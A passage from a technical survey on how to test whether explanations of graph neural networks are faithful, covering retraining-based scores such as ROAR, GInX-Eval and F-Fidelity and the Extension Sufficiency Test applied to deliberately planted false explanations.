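Another way to deal with distribution shift is to train a model on inputs with parts removed, so that its training data includes them. The idea comes from image classification, where removing pixels causes the same kind of shift as removing edges from a graph.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An explainer ranks the pixels in every training and test image. The test replaces the top share t of each image's pixels with the average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the explainer, the faster accuracy should fall as t rises.

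An experiment that replaced randomly chosen pixels shows why retraining might be needed. A standard classifier recognised 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new models trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

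On this test, basic explainers such as Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking on three image datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of several noisy copies of an image, did much better. The test takes a lot of compute, because evaluating 18 explainers at five values of t on three datasets, with five runs of each combination, requires training 1,350 models.

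Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data, where each example has 16 features x and a label y:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \mathbb{1}[z > 0]$$

z, η and **ε** are random and differ between examples, while the vectors **a** and **d** stay fixed. Only the first four entries of **a** are nonzero, so the other 12 features do not depend on z, which determines the label. Hooker and colleagues removed those 12 features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone, which they consider the correct result for a bad ranking.

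But the original model uses those 12 features. Every feature contains the shared noise η, which is typically ten times as strong as the signal. The model is a least-squares fit that cancels this noise by combining features, and it generally gives some weight to the 12 that contain only noise. Once they are removed, the noise no longer cancels. A retrained model can cancel it using only the remaining four features. Retraining correctly shows that the 12 features add little information about the label, and the test without retraining correctly shows that the original model depended on them.

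### What the removed region can reveal

A retrained model can learn from where the input was removed as well as from what remains. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this for missing pixels, and Rong and colleagues (2022) developed the objection in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If an explainer marks a bird's outline exactly, replacing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped patch, and the new model can learn to recognise the species from the patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a precise explanation a poor score. Their alternative, ROAD, changes the removal procedure to reduce this information leak and the computation needed for retraining.

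In a test that trains a model on the explanation alone, the leak raises the explainer's score. Suppose an explainer returns one arbitrary edge for every graph the model classifies as mutagenic and two for every other graph. A new model could predict the class perfectly by counting edges, even though the edges don't explain the prediction.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred the explanations of image classifiers without using the image or the model. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it usually improved the scores. They made 81 comparisons for each type of blur, across three datasets, nine explanations or baselines, and three removal levels. A Gaussian blur gave a better ROAR score in 76 comparisons and a better ROAD score in 78.

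This is probably because blurring turns scattered pixels into solid patches, and removing solid patches destroys more of an image's content. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. A similar bias could favour graph explainers that return connected subgraphs, such as SubgraphX, although these experiments cover only images.

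An example by Song and colleagues shows that an explanation unrelated to the model can score better than a correct one. The input is two random bits, and the label equals the first bit. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second bit, and an explainer correctly reports this. The explanation scores poorly because the label can still be read from the first bit after the second is removed. A rule that always selects the first bit gets the best possible score for any model, since its choice doesn't depend on the model. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether an explainer finds the dataset's key features.

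### Fine-tuning at every removal level

*GInX-Eval* brings the approach to GNNs, with fine-tuning in place of training from scratch:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test graph and rank the edges.
2. Remove the top share t of the edges from each graph.
3. Fine-tune the original GNN on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.

The procedure repeats these steps for t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on, starting from the original edges each time. The GInX score is the error rate after fine-tuning:

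$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t)$$

A high score means that the removed edges contained information that the model can't recover from the rest of the graph. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to errors that appear early:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

Suppose an explainer's error rate is 0.05 on full graphs, 0.35 at t = 0.1, and 0.45 from t = 0.2 onwards. Its EdgeRank is 1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.39. If another explainer's error rate stays at 0.05 up to t = 0.4 and then jumps to 0.45, its EdgeRank is 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. Both explainers eventually remove the same information, but the first ranks it higher.

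The main check compares three artificial explainers on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains two to five houses or grids. Truth marks the reference explanation, Inverse marks everything else, and Random gives each edge a random score. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three as edges were removed. With fine-tuning, it fell sharply for Truth once 10% of the edges were gone, began to fall for Random after 20%, and didn't fall for Inverse, which is the result one would want if the score is meant to measure information about the label.

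### The case against ordinary keep-only scores

*GInX-Eval* also uses the artificial explainers to criticise the keep-only test, which it reports as one minus the average absolute change in probability. Truth scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with a reference explanation except Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings. The best explainer by far was Inverse on MNISTbin (graphs made from images of the digits 0 and 1) and Random on BA-2Motifs.

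The comparison didn't control for explanation size, so these results may be less damning than they look. The artificial explainers kept their full masks, while the real explainers kept only their top ten edges. The reference covers about 24% of the edges on MNISTbin, so Inverse kept about 76% of each graph. Random gives practically every edge some weight, so its full mask leaves out almost nothing. Large explanations have an advantage in these tests, which could account for both wins without any distribution shift.

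The choice between hard and soft removal also changed the rankings. Hard removal deletes the edges that the explanation leaves out, while soft removal keeps them in the graph with a weight of zero. The top three methods differed between the two versions on every dataset except Benzene.

Soft removal can have little effect on a GNN. In the version of GIN that these experiments use, the layer transforms an edge's weight and adds it to the neighbour's representation, so a weight of zero doesn't block the message. The zero weights are also part of the model's input during fine-tuning, so the model can learn directly from the explainer's choice of edges.

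This may be why accuracy usually falls by tenths with hard removal but only by hundredths with soft removal. On MUTAG, removing 90% of the edges in Truth's order lowered accuracy by 10 points with soft removal after fine-tuning, compared with either 18 or 28 points with hard removal (the paper gives both figures). The main results therefore use hard removal.

### Which explainers beat random edges?

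No explainer clearly and consistently beat Random. *GInX-Eval* compares explainers at a removal level based on the size of the reference explanation, such as 10% for MUTAG and 30% for BA-2Motifs. On datasets other than Benzene, the gradient methods and Occlusion (which removes parts of the input one at a time) had the lowest scores, below Random. *GInX-Eval* describes GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer, GSAT and D4Explainer as "competitive" with Random and Truth, which is a weaker result than beating Random.

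The text is inconsistent about PGExplainer and RCExplainer. In one passage it lists them among the methods that do no better than Random, and in another it reports that they perform well on the GInX score but rank edges poorly. It recommends PGM-Explainer, GNNExplainer, GraphCFE and D4Explainer because they do well on both GInX and EdgeRank.

A tie with Random is also hard to interpret, because Truth did about as well as Random on every dataset with a reference except Benzene. The proposed reason is that informative edges depend on each other, so losing any of them can destroy the pattern, as when a house motif loses one edge. If so, the test has little power to separate a good explainer from a random one on these datasets.

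Some models lose little accuracy when edges are removed. On MNISTbin, removing most of the edges raised the error rate by only about 0.01, probably because the node features include the position and brightness of each image region. On MUTAG, a fine-tuned model reached 85% accuracy with a random half of the edges removed, compared with about 91% on full graphs.

Fine-tuning took 24 to 291 seconds per run on these fairly small datasets, and each explainer needs a run at every removal level. *GInX-Eval* therefore proposes using the procedure to validate reference explanations and scores that take less compute, not for routine use.

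### Fine-tuning once, with random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid both the repeated training and the label leak. They make one copy of the model and fine-tune it on inputs with random parts missing. The masks don't depend on any explainer or class, so the copy can't learn to associate a pattern of gaps with a label. The training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_r(X - P_\beta \odot X),\, Y\big)\Big]$$

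where $f_r$ is the copy, ℓ is the usual classification loss, and $P_\beta$ is a random mask that selects up to a share β of the input for removal. The default β is 0.1.

The scores are then similar to the randomised scores for graphs, which delete only part of the explanation or its complement. If the input has n elements and the explanation has s of them, the test removes

$$k_+ = \min(\alpha s,\; \beta n) \qquad\qquad k_- = \min\big(\alpha(n-s),\; \beta n\big)$$

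elements at random from the explanation and from its complement respectively, with α = 0.5 by default. The removal score is the resulting fall in the copy's accuracy:

$$\mathrm{FFid}_{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[f_r(x_i) = y_i\big] - P\big(f_r(x_i^{-k_+}) = y_i\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_i^{-k_+}$ is the input after removal, and 50 random draws estimate the probability. The keep-only version uses $k_-$ instead. The limit βn keeps the test from removing more elements from an input than were removed during the copy's fine-tuning. For an input with 1,000 elements, for example, the test removes 50 from an explanation of 100 but only 100 from an explanation of 400.

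Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on images, time series and text. They took explanations from standard explainers, added increasing amounts of noise, and checked whether each score ranked the noisier versions lower. The table gives rank correlations over explanation sizes from 5% to 95%. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain small images, and Boiler contains sensor readings from machinery.

| Data and explainer | Test | Ideal | Ordinary | ROAR | Randomised | F-Fidelity |
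|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | removal | −1 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | removal | −1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | removal | −1 | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | removal | −1 | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Boiler, Integrated Gradients | keep-only | 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

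F-Fidelity is best or tied for best in every row, and ROAR is often no better than the ordinary score. But the randomised score, which needs no training, is already perfect in three of the five rows, so fine-tuning improves on it only in the other two. On the two text datasets, even the ordinary scores are nearly perfect.

The difference between data types matches how much accuracy the original models lose when input is missing. Masking 10% of each image cut one CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 73% to 42%, but the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. Masking the same share of each text cut a text model's accuracy only from 82% to 80% without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring this loss first, and using the simpler scores if accuracy barely changes.

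### Finding the size of the explanation

F-Fidelity can also suggest how large an explanation should be. Once the limit βn applies, including unimportant elements dilutes the explanation and lowers the removal score, as it does when Azzolin and colleagues delete a fixed number of elements.

Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised case. They assume that the input's elements fall into tiers of importance, with $c_1$ elements in the top tier, and that the chance of a correct prediction depends only on how many elements of each tier remain. They also assume that the explainer ranks elements correctly by their Shapley values, which average an element's contribution over different sets of other elements. Under these assumptions, the removal score never falls as the explanation grows to $c_1$ elements, and never rises as the explanation grows beyond the larger of $c_1$ and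 βn/α.

With the default settings, βn/α is 20% of the input. If 300 of 1,000 elements belong to the top tier, the score starts to fall at 300, which reveals the tier's size. If 50 do, the theorem guarantees only that the peak is between 50 and 200. Small explanations, such as an NO₂ group in a large molecule, would therefore need a lower β or a higher α. The tiers must also be the same size for every input, which is a strong assumption for graphs.

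### Training on explanations and testing on shifted data

Zhang and colleagues use training for a different purpose in their 2026 Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which measures whether an explanation helps a new GNN make correct predictions on data unlike its training data. If the explanation contains the true cause of the label, a model that concentrates on it should predict more accurately when other features of the data change.

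They don't cut down the graphs. For each explainer, they mark the top 30% of nodes in every graph, find the connected pattern that occurs most often among the marked nodes, and then mark every occurrence of that pattern. A new GNN trains on the full graphs with a penalty for being sensitive to the other nodes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_v \Big(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\Big)^2$$

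The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for the rest, and $\nabla_v$ measures how strongly a node's features affect the output. EGS is the percentage improvement over a GNN trained without the penalty, so an increase in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 on the shifted data gives an EGS of 5.

Zhang and colleagues split each of two synthetic and two molecular datasets into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, then trained on one part and tested on the other three. They trained 11,200 models in total, covering eight explainers, the reference explanation, an unguided baseline, four GNN architectures and five folds.

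With the reference explanation and a GAT, EGS was positive in all 32 reported combinations, from 0.01 to 10.58, but each value is the best result among the three test parts. If the penalty did nothing and gains and losses were equally likely, the best of three independent results would still be positive 88% of the time. A GIN got negative scores on two parts of a molecular dataset, even with the reference explanation.

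On MUTAG, most explainers scored above 0 but well below the reference. On the synthetic TRIANGLE dataset, many scored exactly 0, more because of how patterns were extracted than because of the explainers themselves. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty disappeared.

### Adapting only the classifier

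Tai and colleagues make the smallest change to the model in their work on self-explaining GNNs. These GNNs predict with an encoder, which turns the weighted graph into a vector, and a classifier. Self-denoising changes the edge weights, which can disturb the prediction. To offset this, they fine-tune only the classifier for ten epochs on the denoised explanations. They then choose the strength of denoising by the fine-tuned model's accuracy on validation data.

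With a GIN encoder, accuracy improved in every combination of four models and four datasets except one that was already at 100%. The effect on Fid− was mixed. For CAL, one of the self-explaining models, Fid− on BA-2Motifs was 17.1% originally, 17.6% after denoising and 1.5% after adaptation. With a GraphSAGE encoder, adaptation made Fid− worse for three of the four models on Benzene. Distribution shift may explain the improvement for CAL, but it can't explain all the Fid− results if removing the shift sometimes makes the score worse.

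### Is it still the model being explained?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model isn't the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were still very likely informative to the original model. The drop shows that those inputs carried information about the label that the remaining inputs couldn't replace, but it doesn't show that the original model used them.

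In an invented dataset, every mutagenic molecule has both an NH₂ group and a chlorine atom, and other molecules have neither. A model trained on it uses only the chlorine, so the faithful explanation marks the chlorine. If the model can handle a molecule with parts removed, ordinary Fid+ is high for the chlorine and zero for the NH₂ group.

Under ROAR or GInX-Eval, both explanations score equally badly. When the chlorine is missing, the new or fine-tuned model can learn to use the NH₂ group, and vice versa. GInX-Eval starts from the original model's weights, but it allows up to 200 epochs of fine-tuning, as many as the original training, so nothing keeps the model close to its old behaviour.

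F-Fidelity changes the model less, but random masking still encourages the model to learn a backup feature. Whenever the mask hides the chlorine, the copy gets a lower loss if it has also learned to recognise NH₂. Removing the chlorine then affects the copy less than it would affect the original. Zheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly preserves the original decision boundaries, and they report high agreement on unaltered images. They also find that agreement falls as β rises.

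Similar accuracy alone is weak evidence that two models are similar, since models that are each right 73% of the time could disagree on as many as 54% of inputs. Even complete agreement on unaltered inputs wouldn't show that the models use the same evidence. In the invented dataset, a model that uses chlorine and a model that uses NH₂ agree on every molecule.

EGS uses the original model only as the source of the explanations. If the shifted data contain molecules with chlorine but no NH₂, guiding a new GNN towards NH₂ should help and guiding it towards chlorine should hurt, so the faithful explanation, chlorine, would get the worse score. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' stated aim of finding the cause of the label, but it makes EGS unsuitable for detecting that a particular model relies on a shortcut.

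Adapting the classifier leaves most of a self-explaining GNN unchanged, including the part that selects the edges. But the new classifier may use information in the encoder's vector that the old classifier ignored. High accuracy after adaptation therefore shows that the explanation contains enough information to predict the label, but it doesn't show that the old classifier relied on that information.

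Running tests both with and without retraining can still be informative. If removing a part changes the original model's predictions but accuracy recovers after retraining, the part wasn't essential for predicting the label. The original model either relied on the part or couldn't handle the cut-down graph. We can't tell which from retraining, because it removes both the model's reliance on the part and its unfamiliarity with cut-down graphs.

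The objection disappears if the fine-tuned model is also the one people use. A chemist could fine-tune a GNN with random masks, check that it is still accurate, and only then run an explainer on it. The scores would describe the model that makes the predictions, and its training data would include graphs cut down as much as those in the test, provided the test stays within the masking range.

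## Testing the scores on explanations known to be wrong

Researchers usually validate a score for GNN explanations in two ways. Some compare it with reference explanations, as Fang and colleagues did when they checked OAR against recall. Others degrade a reference explanation step by step and check that the score gets worse, as Zheng and colleagues did for the randomised scores. Neither method shows whether a score would reject a false explanation.

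A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If five increasingly degraded explanations score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, the correlation is perfect, but a user who saw only the last explanation and its score would probably accept it. The degraded versions are also a narrow sample of wrong explanations, since they mix pieces of the right motif with random edges. They are unlikely to include a subgraph that preserves the model's output for some unrelated reason.

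An explanation can also match the reference and still be misleading. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues used images of digits in which two coloured corner regions also reveal the digit. They planted explanations that mark only the digit and its surroundings, and these matched the usual reference almost perfectly. But swapping the corner colours for those of another digit cut accuracy from about 100% to 0.1% for one model and 3.4% for the other. The models depended on the corner colours, which the explanations left out, yet validating a score against the reference would penalise it for rejecting these explanations.

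A more direct test uses explanations known to be false. Researchers have to construct these because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard. For language models, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a test that edits a model's knowledge to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful written explanations, then counts how often a metric scores the faithful one higher. All the metrics often did no better than chance. For GNNs, Azzolin and colleagues planted false explanations in self-explaining models.

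### A false explanation in a counting task

The simplest dataset, RBGV, has 5,000 graphs. Each contains up to 100 red and blue nodes with random edges between them, plus one green node and one violet node with no edges. The model must decide whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so the model can't use their presence to determine the answer.

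A self-explaining GNN can still be right every time while marking only one of these two nodes. Its first part, the selector, marks the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The second part answers "no" if it receives the green node and "yes" if it receives the violet one. For any other input, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The marked node determines the second part's answer, but the explanation doesn't show that the answer came from comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes.

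Azzolin and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind are optimal under the training objectives of five self-explaining designs, including GSAT, CAL and SMGNN. The proof assumes that the selector fully includes or excludes each node and always includes at least one. Several of these objectives reward both accurate predictions and small explanations, and a single node that encodes the answer gets the best possible score on both. Outside graph research, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already proved that when a selector and a predictor learn together, the selector can encode the class in its choice of a single feature.

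Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones. The model outputs "no", and its explanation is the green node. The table shows how the model responds to different changes.

| Change to the graph | Probability of "yes" | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Keep only the green node (Fid−) | 0 | The green node is sufficient |
| Delete random edges from the complement (randomised Fid−) | 0 | The green node is sufficient |
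| Swap in the complement from another "no" graph | 0 | The green node is sufficient |
| Remove the green node (Fid+) | 0.5 | The green node is necessary |
| Remove the three red nodes | 1 | The green node is not sufficient |

The green node passes Fid− because a graph with no red or blue nodes is a tie, and the model outputs "no" for ties. Deleting edges can't change the number of nodes of each colour. The complement swap fails because the replacement comes from a graph with the same label, which also has at least as many red nodes as blue.

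Fid+ fails for a different reason. Removing the green node changes the output because the second part of the model uses it as a signal. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity scores are unsuitable for finding this kind of failure. Requiring good results on both Fid+ and Fid− doesn't help, since the green node scores well on both.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The last row of the table reveals the problem because it removes part of the complement and leaves the rest. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) covers every change of this kind:

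$$\mathrm{EST}(S,G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

G is the input graph, S is the explanation subgraph, f is the model, and d measures the difference between two outputs. EST is the largest difference between f's output on G and its output on any graph G′ that contains S and is contained in G. Most other sufficiency scores average over their changes, so many changes with little effect can mask one with a large effect. EST avoids this by taking the maximum. If d counts only changes of class, an explanation with an EST of 0 contains a prime implicant. Such an explanation is strictly sufficient, but only against deletions.

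In the example, six nodes lie outside the explanation (three red, two blue and one violet), so there are 64 possible sets of nodes to keep alongside the green one. Blue nodes outnumber red ones in 12 of these sets. Six of the 12 include the violet node, and in those the answer changes to "yes". In the other six, the selector has no violet node to mark, and the probability of "no" falls to 0.5. The largest change in this probability is therefore from 1 to 0, and EST is 1, the worst possible value.

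Larger graphs have too many subgraphs to check, so the practical version draws a random sample. Each draw keeps the whole explanation, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then keeps each remaining edge with probability one half. In the example, each draw has a 19% chance (12 in 64) of changing the answer, so 50 draws are almost certain to expose the green node.

### Rejection ratios on planted explanations

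Scores on different scales are hard to compare, so Azzolin and colleagues turn each one into a decision to accept or reject. For scores that change the complement, the rejection ratio is

$$\mathrm{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,S)\in D}\;\max_{G' \in I(G,S)} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(G') \neq \hat{y}(G)\big]$$

where D is a set of graphs with their explanations, and I(G, S) contains the changed graphs that the score allows. A single changed prediction is enough to reject an explanation. For scores that change the explanation itself, the rule is reversed, and a single *unchanged* prediction is enough. An output close to undecided, such as a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 with two classes, also counts as a changed prediction. The benchmark allows up to 50 changes per explanation, although Fid+ and Fid− have only one each.

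The test covers four datasets and three self-explaining models: SMGNN, GSAT and DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The planted explanations mark the green or violet node in the counting task, background regions in MNIST superpixels, and carbon or hydrogen atoms in MUTAG. In SST2P, a set of short film reviews, they mark a comma or a full stop that the researchers added to every review as isolated nodes. The models were about as accurate as normally trained ones, and sometimes more accurate.

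All these explanations are meant to be false, so an ideal score would reject 100% of them. The table gives the lowest and highest average rejection ratio among the three models, in percent. A dash means the explanations had no edges to delete.

| Score | Counting task | MNIST superpixels | MUTAG | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
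| Randomised Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Randomised Fid+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Complement swap | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fixed number of deleted edges | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST is the only score in the table that rejects about half or more of the false explanations on every dataset. Fid+ does worst on MUTAG, where removing all the marked atoms almost always changes the prediction, so the explanation looks necessary. Fid− varies widely between training runs, even for a single type of model. For GSAT on the counting task, it rejected 12% of the false explanations on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points over five runs.

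The MUTAG explanations are less clearly false than the others. The numbers of carbon and hydrogen atoms don't reveal the label, but carbon atoms make up much of a molecule, and their arrangement could carry some information about it. The explanations still leave out the nitrogen and oxygen atoms that chemists would look for.

A score could also do well in this benchmark by rejecting everything. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues planted explanations that contain all the relevant evidence. On the counting task, these mark all the red nodes when the answer is "no" and all the blue nodes when it is "yes". EST rejected about 1% of these explanations, and between 1% and 7% of similar ones on the digits. The complement swap rejected 76% to 93% on the counting task and 35% to 86% on the digits, so its 99% in the table is weaker evidence that it can detect false explanations. On the counting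 task, it accepted almost all the false explanations and rejected most of the good ones.

The complement swap is consistent with its own definition of sufficiency, though. Suppose an explanation marks all three red nodes in a graph that has only two blue ones. Those red nodes guarantee a "no" if nodes can only be deleted, but not if blue nodes can be added. If the swap brings in 50 blue nodes from another graph, the answer should change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes the more general point that a score can reliably measure a requirement that isn't the right one for the purpose.

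### Failures in normally trained models

Azzolin and colleagues also found false explanations that nobody had planted. They trained the same models with the models' ordinary objectives, but chose settings that favour small explanations. DIR, for example, kept 1% of the nodes on the counting task instead of 50%. The table leaves out two DIR models with low accuracy. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | Rejected by randomised Fid− |
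|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting task | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Counting task | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Counting task | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNIST superpixels | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNIST superpixels | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
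| Film reviews | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

In one training run on the counting task, SMGNN marked green and violet nodes for the answer "no", much like the planted explanations. EST rejected 99% of these explanations and Fid− rejected none. In other runs, SMGNN marked background regions for the digits, and DIR marked the comma and full stop for negative film reviews and often words such as "and", "by" and "of" for positive ones.

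GSAT failed more subtly on the counting task. In one run, it usually marked a single red node for "no" and a single blue node for "yes". These nodes have the right colours, but they don't show that the model compares two totals. They are trivial explanations, the smallest subgraphs that preserve the prediction. Fid− rejected only 0.9% of them, while EST rejected 58.7%.

Other models gave sensible explanations. GSAT marked the digits themselves, and SMGNN marked words such as "worst" and "preachy" in the reviews. The theorem shows that false explanations can be optimal, but training doesn't always lead to them.

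The problem is hard to detect from accuracy. When DIR kept far fewer nodes than usual, its accuracy fell by only about two points on the counting task and the film reviews. A strict size penalty can reduce accuracy more, however. Tai and colleagues found that increasing SMGNN's penalty on BA-2Motifs eventually cut its accuracy from between 95% and 97% to 81%, and that the scores of important edges became less stable.

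### What EST misses and what it wrongly rejects

If EST checked every subgraph, it would reject the green node in any graph with at least one blue node. In practice, it rejected only about half of the planted explanations on the counting task, probably mainly because it samples subgraphs at random. With 33 red nodes and 30 blue ones, a random half of the nodes contains more blue than red about 31% of the time, so 50 draws will almost certainly find such a subgraph. With 60 red and 20 blue, the chance is about one in 700,000 per draw.

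More draws help only slowly, and each one requires another run of the model. For GSAT on the counting task, the rejection ratio rose to about 65% with 1,000 draws, while the other scores either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17%. A search that repeatedly deletes whichever node weakens the prediction most would probably find counterexamples faster in lopsided graphs, because it would remove red nodes without removing blue ones.

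Like other sufficiency scores, EST does not detect redundancy. The normally trained GSAT model included every word of the film reviews in its explanations, and EST rejected none of them.

Distribution shift can also cause the opposite error, a false alarm in which a faithful explanation is rejected. Azzolin and colleagues tolerate this because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than accept false ones. Their check with good explanations suggests that false alarms are rare on the counting task and the digits, but it doesn't include MUTAG, where EST rejected 65% and 75% of the normally trained models' explanations. It is hard to judge by eye how many of those were false.

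Some models are so sensitive that EST would reject almost anything smaller than the whole graph. In *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) studied a model that predicts whether molecules inhibit HIV. Deleting one random node from each of 50 molecules that the model had placed in the rare positive class changed 67% of the predictions, and deleting three nodes changed 94%. Rejecting a small explanation for such a model is correct in that the explanation doesn't guarantee the prediction, but the rejection is little evidence of whether the explainer chose well.

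### Post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explainer is less able to obscure the reason for a prediction, because it explains a finished model that wasn't trained to predict from the explainer's marks. An ordinary GNN that compares red and blue nodes doesn't use the green one. Fid− is still perfect for the green node on a "no" graph, because the model predicts "no" when there are no red or blue nodes. But removing the green node no longer changes the prediction, so Fid+ is 0. The two scores together therefore show that the explanation is false, which they couldn't do for the self-explaining model.

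Both scores can still be perfect for a misleading fragment. Suppose a graph has three blue nodes and two red ones, and an explainer marks one blue node. That node alone gives "yes", since there is one blue node and no red ones, so Fid− is 0. Removing it leaves a tie, which changes the answer to "no", so Fid+ is 1 in label form. A reader could easily take that node for the whole reason, although the model compared all five. EST would reject this explanation because the marked node and the two red ones together give "no".

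EST needs only a model and a subgraph, so it also works for post-hoc explanations. But the benchmark contains only self-explaining models, so its rejection ratios may not hold for post-hoc explainers. A similar benchmark for those explainers would need models built so that the reasons for their predictions are known, such as a GNN with its weights set by hand to count colours.

An explainer that searches for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction can easily pick such fragments. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) argues that spurious correlations heavily affect explainers of this kind.

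Work on text shows that an explanation can pass a test without using the model's reasoning. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) attacks EVAL-X, a pair of scores intended to catch explanations that merely encode a label. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator model to predict the label from the explanation. The attack selected words strongly associated with the predicted label, which was the only information it took from the model being explained. On film reviews, ten such words gave the evaluator an accuracy of 83.7%, enough to escape detection.

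A graph explainer could do the same by marking an NO₂ group whenever a model predicts "mutagenic". If the model actually relies on chlorine, Fid+ computed on that model should show that the explanation is false. A separate evaluator could fail to detect this, just as a retrained model could.

### Comparing explanations with random subgraphs

A simpler check is to score an uninformed explanation. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of self-explaining GNNs with random subgraphs of the same size. It tested GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN on four datasets and averaged the results over five runs. GISST learns which edges and features to focus on, while the others compare parts of a graph with learned prototypes.

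The table gives some of the results, with the model's explanation first and the random subgraph second. Unfaithfulness and Fid− should be low, and Fid+ should be high. BBBP is a set of molecules labeled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood. BaMS is a set of synthetic graphs whose label depends on which of three motifs they contain.

| Dataset | Model | Unfaithfulness | Fid− | Fid+ |
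|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | GISST | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+T | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| BaMS | PIGNN+P | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |

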